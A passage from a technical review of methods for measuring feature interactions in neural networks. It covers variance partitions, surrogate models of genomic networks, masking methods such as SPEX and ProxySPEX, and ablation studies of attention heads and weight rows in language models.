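The method also needs enough variety in the data. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, require that, for any split of the features into two groups, each combination occurs at least some fixed fraction as often as it would if the groups were independent. The condition fails if a combination that independence would allow never occurs. Ferrere and colleagues then choose among the possible decompositions by accepting additive terms first and adding interactions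 only when they improve the fit. This preference for simplicity is reasonable, but with it they would describe the XOR gate above as a sum.

Their analysis of a mushroom dataset shows how little of the space of feature combinations such data may cover. The dataset contains 8,124 of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible combinations of its 22 features. Additive effects reproduce the classifier's outputs almost perfectly on those mushrooms, but this is no evidence about the unobserved combinations.

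Another option is to transform the features so they are uncorrelated. Hahn and colleagues do this by adding a layer in front of an image network that converts uncorrelated combinations of pixels back into the original image. The network's outputs stay the same, but the mean dimension now describes combinations of pixels instead of single pixels. Uncorrelated features can also still be dependent in other ways.

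### What the share measures under a declared design

An experimenter who controls the inputs can avoid most of these problems by making the features independent, fixing how often each state occurs and reporting both choices. The additive share is then the R² of the best additive model on those inputs, so it measures how well someone could predict the output by adding up one effect per feature.

Breeders use additive variance to predict the resemblance between relatives and the response to selection. Huang and Mackay want to keep it for these predictions, neither of which requires knowing how the genes act.

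The additive model predicts well only for the population it was fitted to. At p = 0.9, the best additive model of the AND gate predicts 0.99 when both features are present, 0.09 when one is, and −0.81 when neither is. The last prediction is far off, but it applies to only 1% of inputs. If the same model is used at p = 0.1, where both features are usually absent, its R² falls from 0.95 to about −53.

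A balanced design, with independent features and equally common states, gives every combination the same weight. This weighting is also a choice, and it may not resemble the inputs the network normally receives. But no combination is too rare to affect the result, and the shares of two networks tested this way can be compared. Varying the design is a further check. Hoyt and Owen sampled pixels from 13 distributions, and Hahn and colleagues point out that the mean dimension stayed far below the number of pixels in all of them. This is better evidence for low-order behaviour than any one distribution could provide, though the pixels were independent in every case.

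The additive share, measured as predictive accuracy, differs greatly between tasks. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, additive effects alone reproduce 88% of the variance in the outputs of a network that predicts California house prices, and 94% for one trained on census incomes. In Ferrere and colleagues' study of categorical inputs, additive effects explain only 0.3% of the variance for a transformer that classifies poker hands. The value of a hand depends on how its cards match, so a single card barely helps predict it.

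The share also describes the model, which may differ from the system it learned. In the study of two-state features, Ferrere and colleagues trained two models on data from a green fluorescent protein. A tree-based model predicted held-out measurements with an R² of 0.59, and additive effects accounted for 97% of the variance in its outputs. A neural network predicted the measurements better, with an R² of 0.72, but additive effects accounted for only 72% of the variance in its outputs. An analyst with only the first model might conclude that the protein was almost additive, but that model had probably failed to learn the interactions.

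### What coefficients and their signs add

A variance share is a ratio, so an interaction's share can change because something else in the network has changed. With balanced, independent features, the interaction accounts for 33% of the variance of x₁x₂ but only 5% of the variance of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Its balanced Walsh–Fourier coefficient is 0.25 in both functions, but the additive effects are three times as large in the second.

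*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) takes these two functions, among other examples, from an earlier study of whether random forests can detect interactions between genes. The earlier study reached a pessimistic conclusion. Lengerich and colleagues point out that its test cases had equally strong interactions and differed mainly in their additive effects. They interpret its results as showing that the forests were better at finding interactions between features with strong additive effects.

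Squaring the coefficients to calculate a share also removes their signs. If present is coded as +1 and absent as −1, the AND and OR gates are

AND = ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)

OR = ¼(3 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

The output variance of an AND gate is 67% additive and 33% interaction, and so is that of an OR gate. In the AND gate, the interaction has the same sign as the additive effects, because each feature has a larger effect when the other is present. In the OR gate it has the opposite sign, because either feature alone is enough to turn the gate on. Removing one feature from an active AND gate therefore turns it off, while removing one from an OR gate changes nothing if the other is still present. We need the sign to predict what an intervention will do, although it reverses if we swap the labels "present" and "absent" for one feature.

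Coefficients also show whether an interaction share comes from a few pairs or from thousands. A mechanism can be simple even when the additive share is low. In Arcadia Science's simulated data, the least additive of the five traits has an additive share of 12%. But each of the 64 loci interacts with at most one other, so 64 additive coefficients and 32 pairwise ones describe the trait completely.

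The same simulation shows how to recover an interaction whatever the frequencies are. For a single genotype, the output's sensitivity to locus i is βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ, where βᵢ is the additive coefficient, βᵢⱼ is the pairwise coefficient, and xⱼ is −1 or +1 depending on the state of the partner locus. The average sensitivity depends on how common each partner state is. But if there are no higher-order terms and both states occur, the difference in sensitivity between genotypes with xⱼ = +1 and those with xⱼ = −1 is always 2βᵢⱼ, which gives the interaction directly.

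## Measuring interactions by changing a network's inputs

A method for measuring interactions is easiest to check on a system whose interactions are already known. Arcadia Science used 10,000 simulated genomes with 64 loci each, and coded the two states of every locus as −1 and +1. Each genome has five traits, and additive effects account for between 12% and 100% of a trait's genetic variance. In the four traits with epistasis, the loci form 32 interacting pairs, and the other 1,984 possible pairs don't interact. The conditions are ideal because the two states are equally common, the loci vary independently, and the traits contain no environmental noise.

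Arcadia trained a network with two hidden layers on 8,500 of the genomes and tested it on the other 1,500. The test R² was 0.997 for the purely additive trait and 0.970 for the most epistatic one. The training code also used the test genomes to decide when to stop training, so both figures may be slightly too high.

### Interactions from the input gradient

The gradient at a locus is the sensitivity described earlier, the rate at which the predicted trait changes as the number coding for that locus increases. Suppose a locus has an additive effect of 0.3 and an interaction of 0.2 with one partner. Its gradient is then 0.5 in genomes where the partner is +1 and 0.1 in genomes where the partner is −1. If both kinds of genome are equally common, these two values give everything we need:

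- Their average is 0.3, the additive effect.
- Their variance is 0.04, the square of the interaction.
- Half the difference between them is 0.2, the interaction itself.

The variance shows that a locus interacts with others, but not which ones. Calculating the variances can still save a lot of work, because there are only 64 of them but 2,016 pairs to test. To find the partners, Arcadia sorted the test genomes into four groups by their states at each pair of loci, averaged the gradients within each group, and combined the averages so that the additive effects cancelled.

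If the partner is +1 in 90% of genomes instead of half, the average gradient rises to 0.46 and the variance falls to 0.0144, although the network has not changed.

The average gradients closely matched the true additive effects in all five traits. The pairwise estimates also followed the true interactions closely, and most pairs that don't interact had estimates near zero. But the estimates for pairs that do interact were only about 0.86 times the true values.

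Arcadia Science strongly suspects that weight decay, a training penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero, caused this shrinkage. The penalty may shrink interactions more than additive effects because a network needs more units to represent interactions. This explanation is plausible, since the penalty was high. Training networks with weaker penalties and checking whether the estimates grow would test it directly, but Arcadia doesn't report doing this.

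The gradient itself is another possible cause. It measures the effect of a tiny change at a locus, which no genome undergoes, so a network could predict every genome correctly and still have the wrong gradients. Running the network on all four combinations of a pair of loci and computing the interaction by subtraction would show whether its outputs have the same shrinkage.

A network can have a high R² even if all its interactions are noticeably too small. If every interaction in its outputs were 14% too small, the resulting error would be 0.14², or about 2%, of the interaction variance. In the most epistatic trait, that is 1.7% of the total variance, which is less than the 3% the network fails to predict.

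This experiment tests a way of reading interactions from a network, but it doesn't show that a network is needed to find them. A regression with a constant, 64 additive effects and 2,016 pairwise interactions has 2,081 coefficients, and it would recover all of them exactly from 8,500 genomes with no noise.

### Adding noise

Arcadia Science then added so much environmental noise that genetic differences caused only 25% of the variance in each trait. Additive effects alone could explain 19.7% of the variance in the trait with the second-largest additive share, but the network explained only 15.4%. The network would seem from this score to have learned no epistasis.

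The gradients suggest that the network did learn interactions. The estimated interactions still followed the true ones closely, although they had shrunk further and many pairs that don't interact now had sizeable estimates. These false interactions make the predictions worse, which can hide the benefit of the real ones, so a low held-out R² is weak evidence that a network has learned no interactions. The additive estimates also shrank, to about 0.45 of their true size.

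Averaging the estimates from 25 networks brought the false interactions close to zero. Arcadia interprets this as random errors cancelling out between networks, and suggests averaging as a way to find epistasis in noisy data. However, the code generates new noise for each of the 25 runs, which is equivalent to measuring every genome 25 times. A real study usually has one set of measurements. Training many networks on that set would average out the randomness of training, but not the errors that measurement noise causes in every network.

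### Networks that read DNA

Biologists also train networks on real DNA sequences to predict, for example, how strongly a stretch of DNA activates a gene. Here the sites are positions in the sequence, and the states are the four nucleotides, A, C, G and T. Experimenters can then run the trained network on any number of mutated sequences without synthesizing the DNA.

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, do this with a method called SQUID:

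1. Choose a sequence and make 100,000 variants of it, changing each nucleotide with a probability of 10%.
2. Run the network on every variant.
3. Fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's predictions. The surrogate adds up additive effects, and optionally pairwise interactions, and passes the sum through a link function.
4. Read the effects from the surrogate.

At each position, about 90% of the variants keep the original nucleotide, and each of the three alternatives occurs in about 3%. The results therefore describe sequences close to the original, and the additive share tends to be large for the same reason as in the AND gate at p = 0.9.

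Including a link function made the additive surrogate fit much better in this example. Seitz and colleagues studied a network that predicts how accessible DNA is in human cells, and looked at sites where the protein AP-1 binds to the seven nucleotides TGAGTCA. Almost any two mutations in such a site reduced the network's prediction to near its background level, and further mutations could hardly lower it. An additive surrogate without a link function can't represent this floor. On one representative sequence, its R² (squared correlation) was 0.584, compared with 0.862 for an additive surrogate with a link function, and the difference was in the same direction across 50 sequences.

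In 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites close together, surrogates with pairwise terms predicted new variants better than additive ones, with or without a link function. Harmful mutations within the same AP-1 site had positive interactions, because one is enough to prevent binding and a second does no further damage. Harmful mutations in different sites had negative interactions, because the sites partly substitute for each other, so losing both lowers the network's output by more than the sum of the separate reductions.

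The nucleotides within a site therefore interact like the inputs to the earlier AND gate, while two neighbouring sites interact more like the inputs to the OR gate. A share of the variance would not show this difference.

### When the link function changes the sign

In one sequence with three AP-1 sites, the surrogate with a link function found positive interactions between some sites and negative ones between others. The surrogate without a link function found positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites. Seitz and colleagues explain that the network's prediction falls quickly as sites are lost and then levels off, and that the pairwise terms of the surrogate without a link function describe this general curve instead of anything specific to a pair.

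Their explanation fits the evidence, but it doesn't make the positive interactions wrong, because losing a second site does lower the network's output less than losing the first. The surrogate with a link function instead describes how the sites combine before the output levels off. It also relies on a flexible curve, built from several sigmoids, which could absorb real interactions more easily than the two-parameter sigmoid that Park and colleagues used for proteins.

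To make SQUID's results depend less on a single sequence, Seitz and colleagues placed binding sites for two mouse proteins, Nanog and Sox2, in random DNA, mutated the sites, and fitted a pairwise surrogate. They again found positive interactions within sites and negative ones between them. When they varied the distance between the sites from 0 to 32 nucleotides, the strength of the interaction rose and fell with the turns of the DNA double helix. The network had no explicit information about the helix, so this is good evidence that it had learned something about how proteins are positioned on DNA.

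The pairwise surrogates become hard to fit beyond about 100 nucleotides. A sequence of that length has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 16 combinations of nucleotides. That makes 79,200 pairwise terms, nearly as many as the 100,000 variants.

Fitting a surrogate also smooths out irregularities in the network's predictions, which can help biologists. Seitz and colleagues compared the predicted effects of single mutations with laboratory measurements for 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease. For Enformer, a widely used genomic network, the average correlation was 0.45 using the network's own predictions and 0.48 using SQUID. But if the surrogate is closer to the biology than the network is, it leaves out some of the network's behavior. Explaining the network, errors included, means accounting for those irregularities rather than treating them as noise.

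### Interactions between binding sites

*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, an October 2025 preprint by Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, describes SEAM, a follow-up method that measures interactions between whole binding sites instead of single nucleotides. SEAM again starts with 100,000 mutated variants of a sequence and calculates how much each nucleotide in each variant contributes to the network's prediction. It then groups variants with similar contribution patterns, so one group might contain the variants in which one binding site is intact and another is broken. Comparing the groups' average predictions gives the interaction between the two sites.

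The grouping also reveals sites that weren't in the original sequence. In a fruit fly sequence, one mutation turned an AP-1 site into a site for TTK, a protein that represses genes, and the predicted activity fell sharply. If we had described the AP-1 site only as intact or broken, we would have put this variant with the broken ones, even though it contains a working TTK site.

None of these methods shows that a cell combines its binding sites as the network does. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, report that networks of this kind perform well on parts of the genome held out from training but inconsistently when generalising across genetic variation. Every variant in a SQUID library requires this second kind of generalisation, so only laboratory measurements can establish that the interactions found in the network also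 occur in DNA.

### Masking words and image patches

Researchers usually measure interactions in text by hiding words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment network gives this sentence a positive score, but hiding "never" leaves "fails to impress", and the score becomes negative. Additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive effects, which is misleading because "fails" has a positive effect only when "never" is present. A pairwise interaction between the two words describes this dependence directly.

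Finding the interactions that matter is difficult because a text of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of up to five words, too many to fit a coefficient for each. Kang and colleagues introduced SPEX, a method that uses carefully chosen masks to avoid listing every group.

SPEX first runs the network on a structured set of masks that combines the Walsh–Fourier coefficients into a few hundred sums. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To find which words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs after switching some words between visible and hidden in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its group of words contains an odd number of the switched ones. For example, switching word 2 changes the sign of the coefficient for words 2 and 5, but switching word 3, or words 2 and 5 together, does not.

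The pattern of sign changes identifies the group. SPEX chooses which words to switch with an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. For a text of 100 words, a few dozen switches are then enough to identify the group, even if some of the signs are wrong. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs in total.

ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues' successor, needs about a tenth as many runs. It uses ordinary random masks and fits decision trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the output by checking a series of conditions, such as whether "never" is visible and then whether "fails" is. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

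A tree's coefficients can be calculated exactly from its predictions. If a tree's only question is whether a word is visible, and it predicts 4 when the word is visible and 2 when it is hidden, the constant is half the sum of the predictions, 3, and the word's coefficient is half the difference, 1. For a larger tree, the same calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works back to the first question. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest totals.

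Butler and colleagues tested it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Number of features | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | Logit for a positive review |
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | Sentences | 64–128 | How unexpected the original answer is |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph) | Words | 256–512 | How unexpected the original answer is |
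| MS-COCO (captioned images) | Image patches and caption words | 60–85 | How poorly image and caption match, relative to others |

On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% more accurately than an additive LASSO. It was also better at finding the features that matter most to the output, since removing the features it chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the additive model. This second result is especially useful because it concerns changes to the original input, whereas the accuracy scores come from inputs with about half their features hidden.

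SPEX did poorly in the same comparison, which used few masks. It matched the additive model only when the number of masks was near the top of the range tested. An experimenter who used SPEX with so few masks might wrongly conclude that interactions added nothing.

### What individual interactions reveal

The recovered interactions sometimes agree with human judgement. HotpotQA includes labels for the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the largest third-order interaction Kang and colleagues found was among the three labelled sentences.

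They also used SPEX to study an error by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They described a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether it was true or false that you should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time, although pulling the lever would help nobody. An additive method attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", so together these words pushed the model further towards the wrong answer than their lower-order effects predict.

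Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the classic trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. This is reasonable, but the interaction only shows which words act together, not whether the model is recalling the classic problem. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by replacing the trolley with a less familiar vehicle.

### The missing breakdown by order

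The gain over an additive model combines interactions of every order. Butler and colleagues don't divide it into pairwise, third-order and higher shares for text or images, although summing the squared coefficients by order would give an estimate. For attention heads inside a network, they separate additive effects from interactions but don't divide the interactions by order. Kang and colleagues report that the groups with large coefficients usually contain fewer than five features. This is useful evidence that the interactions are low-order, but it doesn't show whether most of the interaction variance is pairwise.

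Some of the gain may also come from curvature, since neither these methods nor the additive models they are compared with include a link function. In the AP-1 example, a link function raised the R² of an additive surrogate from 0.584 to 0.862 without adding any interactions. Masked text could behave similarly if the output reaches a floor once enough words are missing. Fitting an additive model with a sigmoid to the same masks would show how much of the 15% to 25% requires interactions between specific words.

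The models fitted to the film reviews are sparse. Each review has at least 256 words, so the roughly 200 coefficients mentioned earlier leave at least about 56 words without an additive coefficient. These coefficients describe only the fitted model, not the network, and each review has its own set.

### Why high-order interactions come with their subsets

ProxySPEX works well partly because large high-order coefficients usually occur together with large lower-order ones. If the coefficient for words 1, 2 and 3 is among the largest, the coefficients for each pair of those words usually are too. Decision trees are good at finding such groups because they add one word at a time.

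Butler and colleagues measured this on 20 inputs from the film reviews and the captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its group and calculated the fraction of the resulting smaller groups whose coefficients were also among the largest. The average was above 80%, but the additive coefficients inflate it. Removing the only feature from an additive term leaves the constant, so these terms all score 100% whenever the constant is among the largest coefficients. A stricter measure, which counts a group only if the coefficients of all its subsets are among the largest, fell as they included more coefficients, but they still consider it strong support for the pattern.

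The pattern also depends on the coding. The earlier eight-word phrase has a single eighth-order term when measured from the fully masked text, but it has 255 equal Walsh–Fourier terms, one for each group of its words, so it passes even the strictest test. Any mechanism that needs several features at once will produce this pattern under balanced masks. The finding is useful for estimation, but it is weak evidence that a network builds its high-order interactions out of simpler ones.

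Fitting one order at a time is safer if nearly all large third-order terms come with large pairwise ones, because cases like the earlier majority vote, which has third-order variance but no pairwise variance, should then be rare. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that ProxySPEX performs worse when high-order terms appear without corresponding lower-order terms.

### Networks that take measurements as inputs

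Many networks take a fixed list of measurements, such as speed, angle and frequency, instead of text. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the partition to these networks by dividing each input's range into a few bins and treating the bins as states. It then fits an additive effect for each bin and an interaction for each pair of bins, and adjusts both to average to zero. With five inputs that each have two equally common states, the method reduces exactly to the classical analysis of a factorial experiment, in which the experimenter tests every combination of states.

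Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over different sets of the others. They used a simulated factorial experiment, a dataset on noise from aircraft wings, and a dataset of about 8,000 examples with eight inputs. ORACLE was generally the best at identifying the strongest pairwise interactions, and its rankings changed the least when they switched to another network trained on the same data.

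This comparison favours ORACLE, however, because the correct answers were the interactions from a functional ANOVA, which ORACLE estimates and Shapley methods do not. On the wing data, a simpler method, which averages the outputs separately for each pair of inputs, ranked the interactions better than the full method. It scored 0.986 compared with 0.909, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This is as expected, since Kim and colleagues define the correct interactions by the same averages.

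Those averages are also unreliable when inputs are correlated. Owen and Prieur showed that subtracting average effects can then create an interaction in a purely additive function. A high score wouldn't reveal this error, because it would be in both the estimates and the answers treated as correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong dependence between features can make their targets misleading.

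The ranking score also depends on the number of bins. On the wing data, it was 0.907 with three bins per input, 0.980 with five and 0.853 with nine. With five inputs, moving from five bins to nine raises the number of independent effects from 180 to 680, and many combinations of bins then contain few or no examples. With too few bins, differences between values in the same bin are lost. Protein sites don't require choosing a number of bins, because chemistry fixes the list of amino acids.

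ORACLE was less competitive on the internal representations of images and text, where a single number may reflect many properties. Kim and colleagues recommend it for data in which each input has a clear meaning.

### A mask as a pair of alleles

Masking satisfies much of what the genetic method requires. Each feature has exactly two states, masked or unmasked, and the experimenter can make both states equally common and mask each feature independently of the others.

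A hidden input is less clearly defined than a second allele, however. Butler and colleagues replaced hidden words in the film reviews with a symbol for an unknown word, and suggest a blank patch for hidden parts of an image. Deleting the words or substituting others could give different interactions. Geneticists also have to choose an alternative, but each of their options is a real amino acid or nucleotide.

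Heavily masked text is also unlike anything the network normally receives. If each word in a 256-word review has a 50% chance of being hidden, the average mask hides 128 words, and fewer than one mask in a million hides under 90, so the sample almost never includes the original review or close variants of it. A surrogate could predict the masked outputs accurately and still be wrong about the effect of removing two words from the full review. SQUID's variants average 10 changes in 100 nucleotides, so they stay much closer to the original, and they are still DNA sequences.

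An experimenter can reduce the problem by hiding fewer words, but combinations of hidden words then become rarer, which makes interactions among the words harder to estimate. Replacing words with plausible alternatives would keep the text readable, but each word would have many possible states instead of two, and the results would depend on which alternatives the experimenter chose.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the images used to train a classifier, treating an image as kept if it was in the training set and hidden if it was left out. They used 300,000 existing networks, each trained on a random half of 50,000 images. A classifier trained on half the images is still an ordinary classifier, so this kind of masking doesn't produce an unusual object whose behaviour needs special interpretation. They found pairs of near-duplicate images whose joint influence was smaller than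 the sum of their separate influences, and other images that helped more in combination. The disadvantage is that each mask requires training a new network.

A larger difference from genetics is that each site in a text belongs to only one prompt. In Arcadia's simulation, locus 12 is the same locus in all 10,000 genomes, so its average effect describes the whole population. The third word of one film review has no counterpart in another. An experimenter can average variance shares over many reviews to learn how much the network typically relies on interactions, but can't average the coefficient of "word 3".

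SQUID suggests a partial solution. Seitz and colleagues found 50 sequences that contain the same pair of binding sites, aligned them at those sites, and averaged the interactions. A study of language models could do the same with a phrase such as "never fails" by collecting many reviews that contain it and measuring the interaction between the two words in each. A consistent interaction would describe how the network handles the phrase in general, while variation would show that other words in the reviews affect the interaction, which is a higher-order interaction.

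## Measuring interactions by removing internal components

An attention head is the same component in every prompt, unlike a word in a film review. Researchers can therefore remove a head on thousands of prompts and average the effect, much as geneticists knock out a gene in many individuals. To look for interactions, researchers in both fields remove two heads or two genes at once.

The output is usually the damage, meaning the rise in loss or the fall in the correct answer's logit relative to the intact network. As with the two GPT-2 blocks earlier, the interaction is the damage from removing both components minus the sum of the damages from removing each one separately. It is positive when removing both does more damage than that sum, and negative when it does less.

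### Two weight rows in a DNA model

DNABERT-2 is a language model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequence. Each of its feed-forward blocks ends in a matrix of weights, and each row of the matrix computes one of the block's outputs. *Structure is not mechanism* studies rows whose outputs are far larger than is typical for their layer. It sets such rows to zero and measures the loss on 256 stretches of the human genome.

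Removing one row in layer 9 raises the loss by only 0.022, and removing another raises it by only 0.006. Removing both raises it by 2.040, which is 2.012 more than the sum of the separate increases, so the interaction is 2.012. Geneticists call this pattern synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives losing either of two genes but not both.

Removing one component at a time would make both rows look unimportant. A variance partition would show that they matter, but most of their effect would appear additive. If these two rows were the only features and each was kept half the time, additive effects would account for 67% of the variance in the loss and the interaction for 33%, the same split as for the balanced AND and OR gates.

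### From single effects to all 45 pairs

To check whether this pair was an isolated case, the researchers removed various combinations of ten high-gain rows in DNABERT-2. They measured 118 combinations of two or more rows, used 78 to fit four models and 20 to tune them, and kept 20 for testing. They then repeated the analysis with 100 other splits of the same 118 combinations.

| Model | Predicted damage | Fitted numbers | Median held-out R² |
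|---|---|---|---|
| Naive additive | Sum of the damage from each row alone | 0 | −0.45 |
| Rescaled additive | The same sum times one constant | 1 | 0.31 |
| Fitted additive | Sum of one fitted effect per row | 10 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise | The fitted effects plus all 45 pairwise interactions | 55 | 0.76 |

On the original split, the fitted additive model had a held-out R² of 0.581 and the pairwise model 0.790. The pairwise model also had the smaller average error on all 100 other splits.

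The naive model and the fitted additive model both assume that the rows act separately, but the naive model is worse than predicting the mean, while the fitted model explains more than half the variance. They differ because the naive model takes each row's effect from the intact network, where removing either of the two layer-9 rows alone does almost nothing. The fitted model estimates each row's effect across combinations in which other rows are missing too, so its additive effects include part of the interaction.

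The pairwise result is more convincing because the researchers had excluded the joint removal of the two layer-9 rows from the 118 combinations. That pair still had the largest of the fitted model's 45 interactions, and did again when the researchers halved the rows instead of removing them.

The variance that the pairwise model misses, about a fifth of the total, is harder to interpret. It could come from interactions among three or more rows, or from a curved relationship between the summed effects and the loss, since none of the four models has a link function. Seventy-eight combinations are also few for estimating 55 numbers, even with ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small by penalising their squares. The researchers didn't fit a third-order model, and ten rows form 120 triples, more than the number of combinations measured.

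### Removing one row cancels the damage from another

The same researchers found a different pattern in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small text model. They removed 36 rows from one layer, one at a time, and then tested three of them in pairs. The figures are percentage increases in the loss:

| Rows removed | Sum of separate effects | Measured effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
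| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Removing row 161 alone raises the loss by 287.2%, while removing row 749 alone raises it by only 2.2%. But with both rows removed, the model works almost as well as before.

A programming error could produce the same result, for example if the code restored row 161 before measuring the pair. The researchers therefore wrote a second implementation and reran every condition. All the values matched, the order of removal made no difference, and after each restoration the loss returned to its original value to ten significant figures.

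A nonlinear output scale can't explain the cancellation either. Removing row 749 slightly increases the loss when row 161 is present and greatly reduces it when row 161 is missing. This is sign epistasis, which no increasing function of the loss can remove. The other negative interaction, between rows 227 and 161, is less clear, because removing either row damages the model so badly that the second removal may simply have less left to damage.

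The cause of the cancellation is unknown, and the researchers propose no mechanism. The two rows are the most similar pair among the 200 largest rows in the layer, so they do not offset each other through opposite weights. The third-order term is also unknown because the researchers report no run with all three rows removed.

### Choosing the right name

The mechanism is much better understood for a task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Alice and Bob, then names Alice again as the giver of a book and stops just before the recipient. The model should continue with "Bob". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect which name occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use that information to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the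 later heads copy the other name to the output.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured the interactions among three groups of these heads:

- Three *primary name movers* raise the logit of "Bob".
- Eight *backup name movers* matter more for this when the primary ones are missing.
- Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name that other heads are copying.

The output is the margin, the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". Erramilli removed a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over prompts that use the same sentence template.

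On one template, removing the primary group lowers the margin by 0.463 and removing the backup group lowers it by 0.350. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower it by 0.813. The measured drop is 1.869, so the interaction is about 1.06. If the margin started at 1.5, the additive prediction would leave "Bob" ahead, but the measured effect would put "Alice" ahead.

The negative group interacts with the primary group even more strongly. Averaged over eight forms of the prompt, removing the primary group lowers the margin by 0.304, while removing the negative group raises it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would raise the margin by 1.966. It rises by only 0.136, and the difference of 1.830 is the interaction.

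Erramilli repeated these measurements with zeros in place of the averages:

| Interaction | Average output | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Primary and negative | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backup and negative | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| All three groups | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The three pairwise interactions have the same ranking under both kinds of ablation and in each of the eight forms of the prompt. The last row is a third-order term, the part of the joint effect that the single effects and pairwise interactions do not explain. It is smaller than most of the pairwise interactions but clearly different from zero.

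### Copy suppression and backup

The interaction with the negative group follows from what those heads normally do. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied one of the two, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), on ordinary web text. Earlier parts of the model often predict a word just because it has already appeared, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 finds the earlier occurrence of the predicted word and lowers that word's logit, which makes other continuations such as "war" more likely.

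McDougall and colleagues tested this account by deleting everything the head does except these steps. The remaining steps reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is strong evidence because the test covered general text, not only sentences about names.

On the name task, the primary name movers copy "Bob" from earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads lower its logit even though it is the right answer. Removing the negative heads therefore raises the margin. Without the primary name movers, there is less of the "Bob" prediction to suppress, so removing the negative heads has little effect.

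The same mechanism makes the primary heads look less important than they are. Removing them also reduces suppression, which offsets some of the loss. Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. McDougall and colleagues removed the three primary heads and measured how much the contribution of every later head changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

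Backup heads account for some of the rest through a different mechanism. They contribute little to the margin in the intact model but raise it once the primary heads are removed.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model recalls facts, removing one attention layer makes another layer's effect larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. It finds self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the repair is incomplete, and removing one of these heads still changes the output noticeably.

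### Predicting partial removals

Removing a whole group shows what happens at an extreme. Erramilli also measured 240 combinations in which any number of heads from each group could be missing, and compared models of the margin by their held-out R²:

| Model | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 |
| Additive, plus primary × backup | 0.774 |
| Additive, plus primary × negative | 0.887 |
| Additive, plus backup × negative | 0.754 |
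| Additive, plus all three | 0.907 |

The additive model doesn't assume that removing four backup heads does twice the damage of removing two, so it can describe nonlinear effects within each group. It loses little by counting heads without identifying them, since a model with a separate effect for every head scored 0.759. The interaction terms multiply the fraction missing from one group by the fraction missing from another.

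The primary–backup interaction is large when both groups are completely removed, but it adds only 0.022 to R² because few of the tested combinations come close to removing both, even though Erramilli deliberately included many with at least two primary heads missing. As with the eight-word phrase in the masking example, a strong interaction explains little variance if the sample rarely includes the conditions under which it is large.

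These gains in R² may differ from the variance shares a balanced design would give, because the sample favours certain combinations. The 9% of variance that the largest model leaves unexplained could include third-order effects and interactions between particular heads, since the model can't represent either.

### Groups hide differences between heads

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examines the same task one head at a time. It removes a head by replacing the head's activations with those from a prompt with three unrelated names, which takes away the information about which name occurs twice.

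Some backup heads contribute more once the primary name movers are removed. Removing head 10.2 lowers the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the primary heads are gone, and head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful. But three other backup heads, which copy names much as the primary heads do, have almost the same effect whether or not the primary heads are present, and their interactions with the primary group are at most 0.02. A positive interaction between two groups therefore doesn't mean that every head in one compensates for every head in the other.

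Single-head effects also depend heavily on the starting point. Removing head 9.9, a primary name mover, from the intact model lowers the margin by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth among the heads. When the researchers instead ran the model on the prompt with unrelated names and restored only head 9.9's original activations, the margin rose by 2.575, the largest effect of any head.

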